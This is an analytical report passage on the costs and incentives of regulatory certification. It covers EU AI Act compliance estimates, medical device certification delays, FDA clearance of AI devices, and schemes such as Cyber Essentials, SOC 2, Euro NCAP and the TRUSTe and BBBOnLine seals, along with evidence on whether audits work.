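The best-known estimates of the cost of complying with the AI Act come from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the European Commission paid for. They imagined an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop, estimated the hours needed to meet each requirement, and multiplied them by a wage of €32 an hour. A company that did none of this work already would spend about €29,000, or 17 per cent of the development cost. An outside examination would add €23,000, made up of €4,800 for the company's own paperwork and €18,200 in fees to a notified body charging €300 to €400 an hour.

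A quality management system costs much more. Setting one up and taking a first product through assessment would cost between €193,000 and €330,050, and maintaining it would cost €71,400 a year. A company that only had to upgrade an existing system would pay between €117,750 and €174,800 at the start. These figures rest largely on the experience of one health software specialist at Philips, who described a firm with 100 employees. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the project's workshop thought these were the most realistic estimates. Most participants considered the wage of €32 too low for AI experts. If they are right, the yearly cost is also too low, because most of it is one person's salary.

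The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, published two larger estimates that soon became better known. It wrote that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025, and a small business up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS, the research institute that led the original study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It suspected that the think tank had applied the 17 per cent to all spending on AI, although the study assumed that only a tenth of systems would be high-risk and that many firms already did part of the work. The study's upper estimates for 2021 to 2025, including outside assessment, add up to about €4.4 billion.

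The objection to the €400,000 is weaker. CEPS supposed that the critics had added the one-off and yearly costs together, but the study also adds them, giving €401,450 as the top of its range for a company with 100 employees and no quality system. That is a fair upper estimate for such a company but a poor guide to what others would pay. Commission staff left quality systems out of their own calculation because most companies making AI already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) still cites the €400,000, along with the 17 per cent, as a reason firms would look for ways around the Act, without mentioning that both figures assume a company with nothing already in place.

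Companies expect to pay more. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral. *Making digital regulation work*, an article based on this research, puts the cost of following the harmonised standards at about €200,000 a year or more for small and medium-sized firms, nearly three times the upkeep cost in the 2021 study. The interviews may capture work that a table of hours misses, but the interviewees had a reason to give high figures.

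At the other extreme, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that the developer of a large general-purpose model would spend between 0.07 and 1.34 per cent of its total investment on compliance. The Future Society wanted stricter rules and based its estimate on a draft of the Act. Even so, its result is consistent with the others, because much of the cost is fixed. A yearly bill of €200,000 exceeds the development cost of the system in the 2021 study, but it is 0.02 per cent of a €1 billion investment.

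The 2021 study also assumed that every high-risk system would need an outside examination. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that under the final Act, most makers of systems for the purposes listed in Annex III can assess the systems themselves. These makers will not pay the €18,200 in fees, but they still need a quality management system, which is the more expensive part.

The number of firms that will face these costs is also disputed. The Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications to be high-risk. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* used a language model and legal reviewers to classify German AI start-ups. Of the 559 it could classify, 142 (25.4 per cent) had a high-risk product, and it concluded that the Commission had been too optimistic. But it classified each start-up by its riskiest use of AI, whereas the Commission was counting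 applications. The full sample had 2,451 uses, so if each of the 142 start-ups had one high-risk use, about 6 per cent of uses would be high-risk. The study does show that many small firms could need a quality system, even if only one of their products is high-risk.

### Delay and the queue for medical device certificates

Renda and colleagues called delayed market entry a major cost but did not put a figure on it. Europe's experience with medical devices suggests this cost can be large. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. It required manufacturers to get new certificates under stricter rules, even for devices they had sold for years. It also moved most medical software into classes that need an outside assessment.

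The notified bodies could not keep up. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, according to Commission figures. Almost 23,000 certificates under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024, most of them that year. Manufacturers told their association, MedTech Europe, in 2022 that certification typically took 13 to 18 months.

Suppose that each month of waiting costs the firm in the worked example €1 million, so *D* = 10 represents a ten-month wait. A wait of 13 to 18 months would raise *D* to €13–18 million, and the firm that was barely willing to apply at a 90 per cent chance of approval would no longer apply. A start-up with enough cash for a year might not survive the wait, however good its product.

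More than half of the companies in MedTech Europe's survey planned to withdraw some of their devices, and those companies expected to drop about a third of their range on average. Around half of those surveyed were giving the EU lower priority for the first approval of new devices. These were only plans, reported to an association that was campaigning for more time, and some of the devices were probably near the end of their commercial lives anyway. But certification costs do give manufacturers a reason to drop devices that sell in small numbers, because they have to pay for each certificate however few they sell. If a certificate costs €300,000 and lasts five years, it adds €3 to the cost of a device that sells 20,000 units a year. It adds €300 to one that sells 200, such as an instrument for operating on newborn babies.

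In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the others, if manufacturers applied by May 2024. This relieved the pressure on existing products but did much less for new ones, which can't be sold until they have a certificate.

AI systems that need an outside assessment could face a similar queue. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, no notified body had been designated under the AI Act by early 2026. The people Renda and colleagues consulted expected prices to rise because a rush of early applicants would be competing for few assessors. The first years are therefore likely to be the most expensive time to apply, so firms have a reason to delay if they can.

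### The option to wait

A firm may do better to wait even when applying now would be profitable. A firm that applies now loses the money it spent on tests and documents if the requirements change, while a firm that waits can still apply later. Economists call this the option value of waiting.

If the alternative earns €50 million, applying is worth 0.9 × 38 − 25 = €9.2 million to the firm with a 90 per cent chance of approval. If the standard is still in draft, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the final version will force the firm to redo €10 million of work, the expected value falls to €6.2 million. If the firm waits a year for the final version, it gets the full €9.2 million a year later, worth about €8.4 million today at an interest rate of 10 per cent. It should wait unless a rival would take more than about €2 million of its profit in the meantime.

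The European Commission asked companies that had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary pledge to prepare for the Act, how much more compliance would cost without harmonised standards (*Commission Staff Working Document*, 2025). A fifth expected an increase of over 80 per cent, 13 per cent expected 50 to 80 per cent, and 27 per cent expected 20 to 50 per cent. The rest gave no figure. The Commission calculated an average increase of 34 per cent, or €68–204 million a year across the EU. The average is that low only if the companies that gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Leaving them out would give an average of about 57 per cent. Both averages rest on companies' guesses, but they suggest that a firm able to wait for the standards could save a good deal.

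Lawmakers make waiting more valuable when they postpone deadlines, as the EU did only weeks before the first high-risk rules were due to apply. A company that had its quality system ready for August 2026 has to maintain it for 16 months before the law requires it. At €71,400 a year, that costs about €95,000, which a competitor that did nothing avoids. The postponement was reasonable, but it also gave firms reason to think the next deadline might move.

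Firms may also wait for each other to apply first. Suppose four firms are in the position at the start of the worked example, with a 60 per cent chance of approval, and they don't compete for the same customers. Whichever applies first expects to lose €8.2 million. If it wins approval, the others can see how the authority interprets the rules. Their chance rises to 95 per cent, their application costs fall from €15 million to €10 million, and each can expect to gain 0.95 × 28 − 20 = €6.6 million. If the first firm fails, the others don't apply and lose nothing.

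Before anyone applies, each of the other three firms can therefore expect to gain 0.6 × 6.6, or about €4 million, from someone else's application. Every firm would follow a successful applicant, but none will apply first, even though the four together would gain about €3.7 million if one did. The other three could solve this by paying the first firm €2.8 million each, but each would prefer to leave the payment to the other two.

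If the first applicant would make a profit, some firm would eventually tire of waiting and apply, even if later applicants would profit more. But if the first applicant would lose money, the route can stay unused until someone outside the industry changes the costs or returns. The simulated approval of an operating area in Germany may help in this way, because it lets the authorities make some of their early mistakes before a paying applicant arrives.

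In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern found that the first high-risk medical device of its kind spent 34 per cent longer in the American approval process than later ones, a difference of 7.2 months. Stern estimated that such a delay added at least 7 per cent to the cost of bringing a new device to market. Small firms were less likely than larger ones to be first with a new kind of device.

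Technical novelty explained little of the difference. Approval became faster once the Food and Drug Administration had published objective guidelines for a type of device, which suggests that uncertainty about what evidence to ask for had been causing delays. Earlier research on drugs, by contrast, found that the first drugs of a kind won approval faster than later ones, so pioneers may not be at a disadvantage everywhere. The study measured only approval times, so it can't show how many firms never applied.

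Driverless transport has similar pioneer costs. According to Bitkom's *Einführung und Skalierung des autonomen Fahrens in Deutschland* (2024), opening a new operating area often requires extensive mapping and on-site help from the driving system's supplier, and operators have to develop procedures that they can improve only with experience. Bitkom was asking for public money, but its description is plausible. A town that waits for another to go first can copy its procedures but still has to pay for its own maps.

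Being first also has advantages. A robotaxi company that opens in Hamburg before its rivals may keep its customers for years, and it can influence how the authority interprets the rules. Firms are most likely to wait where they expect few of these advantages, for example when the first approval mainly establishes that anyone may sell the product.

### Approving software that keeps changing

Driving software may change every few weeks after approval, whereas a gas boiler stays the same. German transport operators therefore object to reassessing the whole system after an update to comfort features, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

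In a hypothetical case, a developer releases an update every four weeks and each assessment takes eight. If assessments run one at a time, only six or seven of its 13 updates a year can be assessed. The developer will probably combine updates into larger packages, which are harder to check. At €50,000 per assessment, six a year would cost €300,000, which is €300 per vehicle for a fleet of 1,000 but €150,000 per vehicle for a pilot with two. The delay can also be dangerous, because vehicles with a known fault stay on the road while the correction waits for approval.

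Exempting comfort updates would help, but someone would still have to check them before release, because even these can affect safety. For example, if an update reduces a bus's braking from 3 to 2 m/s² so that standing passengers don't stumble, the bus needs 48 metres to stop from 50 km/h instead of 32.

In ordinary type approval, carmakers decide which software updates need to go back to the authority. Under UN Regulation No. 156, an authority examines the carmaker's procedure for managing updates and certifies it for up to three years. The carmaker then checks whether each update affects anything the authority has approved, and returns to the authority only if it does. Another solution is for the authority to approve a plan of future changes in advance.

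Medical device assessors have moved in the same direction. According to experts Renda and colleagues interviewed, notified bodies rarely if ever certify medical software by testing the product alone, because they lack the expertise, cannot test software exhaustively, and fear the legal consequences of missing a harmful defect. Instead, they audit the manufacturer's quality system and review its documents. Participants in the project's workshop also thought this method coped better with frequent updates.

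*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) goes further, arguing that no amount of manual work could keep future AI systems compliant at the necessary speed, so software will have to do the checking. That could work for requirements a program can measure, such as whether an update raises the error rate for older users. Judging whether a tired employee can still overrule the system would be much harder to automate.

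Approving a process instead of a product has a serious weakness. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse had a certified quality system that a German notified body audited regularly. The company still filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, and hid this from the auditors until French inspectors discovered it in 2010. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received its implants.

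### How much of the cost is avoidable?

That scandal was one reason the EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation. Checks that are slow and expensive may still be finding real faults. If an assessor discovers that a diagnostic tool performs badly on dark skin, the manufacturer may spend six months collecting better data. It will record this as a cost of certification, although a careful manufacturer would have done the work anyway. Applicants also cause some of the delay themselves. Notified bodies complained that many medical device applications they received were incomplete.

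Companies have an incentive to include such costs when they complain to legislators. TechRound's *Experts Comment* reports a February 2026 survey in which 58 per cent of British and EU developers said that regulation had delayed their launches, with average losses of €94,000 to €322,000 per firm. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems did not yet apply to anyone then, so the conformity assessments they require cannot have caused the delays. Uncertainty about future rules, data protection law or unfinished products might have caused them.

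Investors seem less worried so far. The appliedAI Institute for Europe found no difference in private funding patterns between high-risk start-ups and others. This is weak evidence, as the institute acknowledges, because investors may not have noticed the costs yet.

Official forecasts of regulatory costs have often been too high as well. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), the economists Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared forecasts with later costs for more than two dozen rules, mostly American ones on the environment and workplace safety. Regulators had overestimated total costs more often than they had underestimated them, partly because firms found cheaper ways to comply. But most of those rules required firms to reduce pollution or some other hazard. Under an approval regime, firms also have to wait for somebody else's decision, and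 they can't avoid that wait by innovating.

The 2021 study's cost estimate for the AI Act could be too low, because it left out legal fees and delay, or too high, because it included outside examinations that most firms will not need. Bills from the first companies to complete a conformity assessment will be better evidence than any forecast, although those companies will probably pay more than later ones.

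## Which certification schemes are widely used, and do they work?

Firms do pay for approval when they have a strong enough reason. Makers of AI medical devices received 331 authorisations in the United States in 2025. Tens of thousands of British organisations buy a cyber security certificate every year, and software companies spend months preparing for an audit that no law requires. Nine in ten new cars sold in Europe have a voluntary crash rating.

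### AI medical devices in the United States

A program that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans counts as a medical device in the United States, and its maker can't sell it until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised it. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counted 1,614 authorised AI devices in September 2026, about three-quarters of them in radiology. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) found that the FDA authorised an average of two a year until 2015 and 264 a year between 2023 and 2025. Lee and Youn counted authorisations, so a product appears twice if its maker needed permission for a new version.

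About 96 per cent of the devices went through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. Only 40 devices went through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and 21 through premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence and is meant for high-risk devices.

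A predicate makes the 510(k) route fairly predictable. The maker of a new stroke program can look up how an earlier one performed and prepare similar evidence, whereas the first applicant for a German operating permit has no earlier decision to consult. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) application within 90 days, not counting the time a firm takes to answer questions. In the 2026 fiscal year it charged $26,067 for a 510(k) application and $579,272 for premarket approval, with discounts for small businesses. Only premarket approval blocks lawsuits over a device's design, so legal protection can't explain why 510(k) is popular.

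Under a 2022 law, a maker can also send the FDA a plan that describes future software changes and how it will test them. It can then make those changes without a new application.

Some makers can avoid the FDA altogether. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that Congress excluded products such as software for hospital administration and healthy lifestyles. It also excluded some programs that advise doctors, if the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. A developer might therefore redesign a product to show its reasoning and leave the decision to the doctor, much as European developers can redesign a high-risk system as a "preparatory" tool. The FDA has recently loosened its guidance on both wellness products and software that advises doctors, which may be part of the reason if clearances fall in the next few years.

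The FDA has authorised many AI devices, but according to Mesko, none authorised by September 2026 used generative AI. In March it gave a "breakthrough" designation to RecovryAI's generative AI application for patients, but that designation is not permission to sell. Such a product has no close predicate, but that can't fully explain the gap, since the De Novo route exists for products without one. A chatbot that can invent facts and answer the same question differently on different days is also much harder to test than a program that marks suspicious areas on a scan.

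FDA clearance does not show that an AI medical device saves lives, so the number of clearances is a poor measure of whether patients benefit. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and medical journals for studies of every AI device on the FDA's list by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had a link to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated only three for their effect on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The other devices may still be useful, and a program that measures the volume of a heart in seconds instead of minutes may need only a test of its accuracy.

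Comparison with predicates can also let standards slip. Suppose a hypothetical rule allowed any device that detects at most two percentage points fewer strokes than its predicate. If the first device detects 95 per cent of strokes and each new one is compared only with the last, the fifth successor could detect 85 per cent and still pass.

Recalls give some indication of how well clearance works. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices studied, or 4.8 per cent, half of them within about 14 months of authorisation. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that missing information on clinical performance studies was among the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall. This suggests that requiring such studies would prevent some faults,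 although makers that skip them may also be careless in other ways.

### Cyber Essentials in the UK

The British government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to get organisations to take basic precautions against cyber attacks: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, control over who has access, and protection against malware. For the standard certificate, an organisation fills in a questionnaire, which a certification body reviews. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the organisation's systems. Certificates last 12 months. In 2025 the standard assessment cost an organisation between £320 and £600 before tax, depending on its size.

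CyberSmart, which sells certification services, reports that 46,245 standard Cyber Essentials certificates were issued between July 2025 and June 2026 (*Cyber Essentials Statistics*, 2026). About a third of the holders went on to get Cyber Essentials Plus. The government's total of 61,430 counts those organisations twice. CyberSmart also compared the number of certificates with the number of employers of each size.

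| Size of employer | Certificates as a share of all such employers |
|---|---|
| Large | about 52% |
| Medium-sized | 24% |
| Small | 7.4% |
| Micro | 1.4% |

Cost alone can't explain this pattern, because the smallest firms pay the lowest fee. They have fewer IT staff to help with the questions, but they are also less likely to have a customer who wants the certificate. Suppliers need it for central government contracts that involve personal data or certain IT services, according to Salesforce's *UK Cyber Essentials Certificate* (2026). GRC Solutions' *How to Get Cyber Essentials Certified in 2026* (2026) adds that private customers and insurers increasingly ask for it too. A bakery with four employees has less reason to spend £320 on a certificate than a company that runs payroll for a ministry has to spend £600, even though a cyber attack could put the bakery out of business.

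In one quarter in early 2025, 7,557 of the 10,064 standard Cyber Essentials certificates issued were renewals, according to SC Media UK's *Cyber Essentials Adoption Increases in 2025*. A renewal is better evidence of value than a first purchase, because the organisation already knows how much work certification takes and what benefit it brought. That benefit may have been a government contract rather than better security.

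The evidence that certification improves security is encouraging but weak. The technology minister Narayan (2025) told parliament that certified organisations were 92 per cent less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. He also said the government had no data on whether certified organisations had reported an incident in the past year.

The organisations that seek certification may have been more careful to begin with. Suppose that careful firms make a claim in 1 per cent of years and careless firms in 12.5 per cent, and that all the careful firms get certified and none of the careless ones do. Certified firms would then make 92 per cent fewer claims even if certification had no effect. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the required precautions stop many common attacks. A better test would follow the same firms before and after certification.

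### SOC 2 reports

SOC 2 is an American audit for companies that handle other companies' data, such as a start-up that stores a bank's customer records. A licensed accounting firm examines the company's controls against published criteria. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing. A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion of how the controls were designed on a given date, while a Type II report also covers how well they worked over several months. Companies use these reports much as they use certificates, although a SOC 2 report is not strictly a certificate.

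The first Type II report usually takes just under a year, according to Expert Insights' *SOC 2 Compliance*. The firm prepares for three months, the auditor gathers evidence that the controls work for six months, and writing the report takes several more weeks. Costs vary widely, but tens of thousands of dollars is common once software and staff time are included.

Nobody keeps a public register of SOC 2 reports, and companies generally show them only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, so the total number is unknown. Drata's *SOC 2 By the Numbers* says that about 70 per cent of the company's customers have one, but Drata sells software for passing SOC 2 audits, so its customers are more likely than other companies to have a report. *SOC 2 By the Numbers* is more useful on why companies want one. It says that business customers demand a report before they sign a contract, and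 increasingly ask even very young start-ups for one.

Start-ups have a strong reason to pay for an audit report when customers insist on one. If a first report costs $60,000 and a single bank that requires it would bring in $100,000 of profit, that contract alone covers the cost. The start-up can then show the same report to other customers. With 20 customers, the report costs $3,000 per customer, which may well be less than answering a separate security questionnaire and hosting a separate inspection for each. The customers also save money because they don't have to send their own auditors. Large technology companies have adopted ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, for similar reasons.

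It is harder to know whether SOC 2 makes data safer. The company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, and it has little reason to pay for a thorough audit if its customers only check that a report exists. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* describes how the pressure to obtain SOC 2 reports has led companies to rapidly adopt compliance software and has brought new firms into the audit market. KPMG is a large auditor that competes with these firms, so it has an interest in casting doubt on their work. But customers can check the work themselves, because a SOC 2 report describes which systems the auditor examined and lists any controls that failed. A careful reader will notice if the auditor never looked at the database that holds the bank's records.

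### Euro NCAP crash ratings

Euro NCAP, a non-profit organisation founded in 1996, crashes new cars in laboratories and publishes a rating of up to five stars. Governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups support it. A car can get type approval without any stars, but an estimated 90 per cent of new cars sold in 2022 had a valid rating, according to Euro NCAP's *Year in Numbers 2022*. The rest had an expired rating or had never had one.

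This figure means something different from the number of Cyber Essentials certificates. Carmakers can sponsor tests of their own models, but Euro NCAP can also test a car against its maker's wishes, so high coverage doesn't show that carmakers like the scheme. Carmakers do choose whether to design their cars to score well, and that design work probably accounts for most of their costs.

Euro NCAP's early crash-test results show why carmakers care about its ratings. In 1997 the small Rover 100 got one star, its sales fell sharply, and Rover stopped making it that year. Carmakers complained after the first results that the criteria were too severe for any car to earn four stars for protecting its occupants, but Volvo's S40 did so a few months later.

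There is better evidence that Euro NCAP works than there is for the other three schemes, because its ratings can be compared with what happens in real crashes. The Swedish researchers Anders Kullgren, Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall made this comparison in 2010, using police reports of two-car collisions. The risk of any injury was about 10 per cent lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, and the risk of death was about 68 per cent lower, though with a wide margin of error. Some of the difference may come from other improvements, since cars with more stars also tend to be newer.

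Carmakers can also satisfy a rating in the cheapest way available. Of the 65 models Euro NCAP assessed in 2022, 61 could detect a drowsy driver. Most inferred drowsiness from steering or lane position, and only nine tracked the driver's eyes. ETSC's *How safe are new cars sold in the EU?* discusses a related issue, the advantages and drawbacks of judging cars by laboratory tests instead of real crashes. Laboratory tests can compare two new models before anybody is hurt, but they can reproduce only a limited number of the ways people crash.

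### What brings firms in?

| | FDA clearance of AI devices | Cyber Essentials | SOC 2 | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wants it | the law | government buyers, some insurers and companies | business customers | car buyers |
| What a firm loses without it | the right to sell the device | contracts that require it | customers who insist on it | buyers who care about safety |
| How predictable it is | an earlier device is a guide to the evidence needed | the questions are public | the criteria are public, but auditors use judgement | the tests are public |
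| Easier route | software that falls outside the law's definition of a device | customers who don't ask | questionnaires, or customers who don't ask | an unrated car, unless Euro NCAP tests it anyway |

Only the FDA's scheme is compulsory for everyone who wants to sell the product, so high uptake doesn't require legal compulsion. In all of these schemes, somebody other than the certifier wants the result and can take their business elsewhere. This lowers *A*, the profit from the best alternative, in the rule for when a firm applies. A low price seems less important, since some start-ups pay a hundred times as much for a SOC 2 report as a micro firm would pay for Cyber Essentials.

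Predictability probably helps, but we can't tell how much from these four cases, because all of them are fairly predictable. Strong demand also doesn't guarantee that a scheme works smoothly. Europe's medical device certificates are also compulsory, but manufacturers waited more than a year for them because there were too few assessors.

Four successful schemes could share these features by chance, so a scheme that attracted few users is a useful comparison. In the early 2000s, the Better Business Bureau (BBB), an American organisation that handles complaints about businesses, offered websites a privacy seal called BBBOnLine. It resembled the successful schemes in several ways. The BBB was well known, the programme had about three dozen rules on privacy policies and site practices, and websites could show the seal to every visitor. Yet by 2006 the BBB had issued only 631 certificates, and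 it later closed the programme to new applicants.

The obvious difference is that almost nobody refused to shop at a website because it lacked the BBBOnLine seal. A rival seal, TRUSTe, was also easier to get. The BBB required applicants to join their local branch and evaluated them in detail, which created a backlog, while TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. Fees for large companies were similar, up to $7,000 a year for BBBOnLine and $7,999 for TRUSTe. Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo?* reported in 2006 that more than 2,400 sites displayed the TRUSTe seal, against 600 to 700 for BBBOnLine.

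The easier route therefore seems to have drawn some applicants away, but it mattered less than the lack of demand. In a sample of about 529,000 popular websites, 0.17 per cent had the TRUSTe seal and 0.05 per cent had BBBOnLine's. These figures are hard to compare because of the backlog, since some sites without a seal may have been waiting for a decision. Cyber Essentials is easier to interpret because firms of all sizes answer the same questions, and its uptake is also low where customers seldom ask for it.

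### When the certified are less trustworthy

The economist Benjamin Edelman compiled that sample to test whether the seals identified trustworthy sites. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman 2009) uses data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically and whose advisory board included Edelman. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a different email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed programs the sites offered on a virtual computer and checked for spyware. Edelman classed a site as untrustworthy if it failed these tests.

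| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is useful only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. The TRUSTe seal was on 0.17 per cent of trustworthy sites and 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who saw it should have trusted the site less.

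Edelman calls this adverse selection, meaning that a scheme attracts the participants it should keep out. A dubious site gains more from looking respectable than a famous retailer does, and if the certifier hardly checks, the dubious site can get the seal as easily as anyone else. TRUSTe earned fees from the sites it certified, and it revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

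The effect grew over time. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's tests, but 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 sites on its list in January 2006 did. This share is lower than 5.4 per cent because the list includes less popular sites. Edelman suggests that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which worse sites could then exploit while customers were slow to notice. The trend is less certain than the 2006 comparison because SiteAdvisor had no data from the 1990s, so Edelman had to assume that sites hadn't changed.

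TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. This is a reasonable point, because a seal can attract worse sites than average and still improve them. TRUSTe's rules also covered privacy, not spyware or the volume of email, so SiteAdvisor was testing for things that TRUSTe had never promised. But few shoppers would have known that, and most probably took a badge with "trust" in its name to mean that the site was safe.

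Complex sites have more features that can fail an automatic test and might also be more likely to want a seal, which could explain why TRUSTe members did worse. Edelman checked this by looking only at sites that offered downloads or asked for an email address, and TRUSTe members still did worse. The result for BBBOnLine is weaker. Three of its members were untrustworthy, compared with about seven if they had failed as often as other sites, and a difference of four sites could easily be luck. The result still suggests that BBBOnLine's stricter seal avoided TRUSTe's problem, but most sites did not carry it.

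### Why a weak product might choose a strict certifier

*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) gives a theoretical reason to expect the opposite of what happened at TRUSTe. It analyses a firm that can choose among certifiers. A strict certifier is more likely to reject the product, but its approval is more convincing to customers. The firm therefore needs a strict certifier if customers doubt its product, but can use a lenient one if they already like it.

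In the basic version of the model, a customer gains *a* + *b* + *c* from a product. Everyone can see *a*, its apparent merit compared with the alternatives. Only the certifier can discover *b*, its hidden quality. The firm chooses *c*, a concession to customers such as a lower price, which reduces its profit, *π*. The certifier approves the product if

*a* + *b* + *c* + *απ* ≥ 0.

Here *α* is the weight that the certifier gives to the firm's profit. A certifier with *α* = 0 cares only about customers, and a higher *α* makes the certifier more lenient. Customers know *α*, so approval from a lenient certifier impresses them less. If the product passes, customers buy it if they then expect *a* + *b* + *c* to be at least zero. The firm therefore looks for the most lenient certifier that can still persuade customers to buy.

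For example, suppose hidden quality is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10, and a firm earns 8 if customers buy its product. If the product's apparent merit is −2, customers will buy it only if products that pass have an average hidden quality of at least 2. A certifier that passes everything above −6 achieves this, because the average of −6 and 10 is 2. If the apparent merit is −6, the average must be at least 6, so the certifier must reject everything below 2.

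| Product | Lowest hidden quality that passes | Chance of passing | *α* | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger (*a* = −2) | −6 | 80% | 1 | 6.4 |
| Weaker (*a* = −6) | 2 | 40% | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Weaker, with the price cut by 2 | −2 | 60% | 1 | 3.6 |

At full price, the weaker product needs a certifier that gives half as much weight to the firm's profit. The firm can cut its price to avoid some of this strictness, and in this example it does better by doing so. When concessions reduce the firm's profit by more than customers gain, a weak product will generally need both a stricter certifier and some concessions.

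*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) tested these predictions on nearly 60 bodies that set technical standards. Bodies friendlier to technology owners demanded fewer concessions from them, such as free patent licences. This relationship was stronger in fields with many bodies to choose from. The results fit the model, but they may not carry over to safety certification, because approving a video format is quite different from checking whether a product is dangerous.

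If the model is right, a strict certifier may receive many weak products, so a high failure rate doesn't mean the certifier is unreasonable. The model would also explain why well-known AI companies choose certificates that don't test their AI models, such as ISO/IEC 42001, though customer demand explains that choice equally well.

Lerner and Tirole's model is compatible with Edelman's results because the customers in each case know different things. Lerner and Tirole assume that customers know how strict each certifier is, so a doubtful website gains nothing from a lenient seal because nobody believes it. Most online shoppers couldn't tell TRUSTe from BBBOnLine, so a doubtful website could pick the easier one and look just as good. A bank's security team that regularly reads SOC 2 reports is closer to the customers in the model, at least if it reads the details.

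### The breast implants that passed every audit

A certifier with strict rules can still miss a fraud. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had approval to use only medical-grade gel in its breast implants, but for years it filled most of them with cheaper industrial silicone, which it hid from its auditors.

PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German inspection company. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. Before the auditors arrived, employees hid the industrial gel and the documents that mentioned it. The auditors were there to examine the quality system, and the records they saw showed nothing wrong with it. They did not test finished implants or inspect the company's business records.

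A fairly simple check of purchase invoices might have exposed the fraud. Suppose a company makes 100,000 implants a year with 300 grams of gel in each. It needs 30 tonnes of approved gel, so if its invoices show purchases of only 10 tonnes, something else must be in the implants. The fraud came to light only after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. In 2013, a French court sentenced Jean-Claude Mas, the founder of the company that committed the fraud, to four years in prison.

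TRUSTe certified sites whose bad behaviour was often outside its rules, whereas PIP broke the rules and lied about it. Uptake figures would not have revealed either problem. PIP needed a certificate to sell implants in Europe, so a count of certified manufacturers would have included it until its fraud was discovered.

### Can audits, liability and publicity keep certifiers honest?

After the scandal, the EU began requiring notified bodies to inspect makers of higher-risk medical devices without warning at least once every five years, and to test samples. This makes fraud such as the use of industrial gel harder to hide, but some could still go undetected. If each visit has an even chance of uncovering a fraud, two visits in ten years will miss it a quarter of the time.

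The best evidence on audits comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. In the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a factory falsely as compliant, and the factories reduced their pollution.

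The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to re-measure than the quality of a company's risk management. But the experiment is strong evidence that auditors were misreporting because of how factories hired and paid them, not because they were incompetent.

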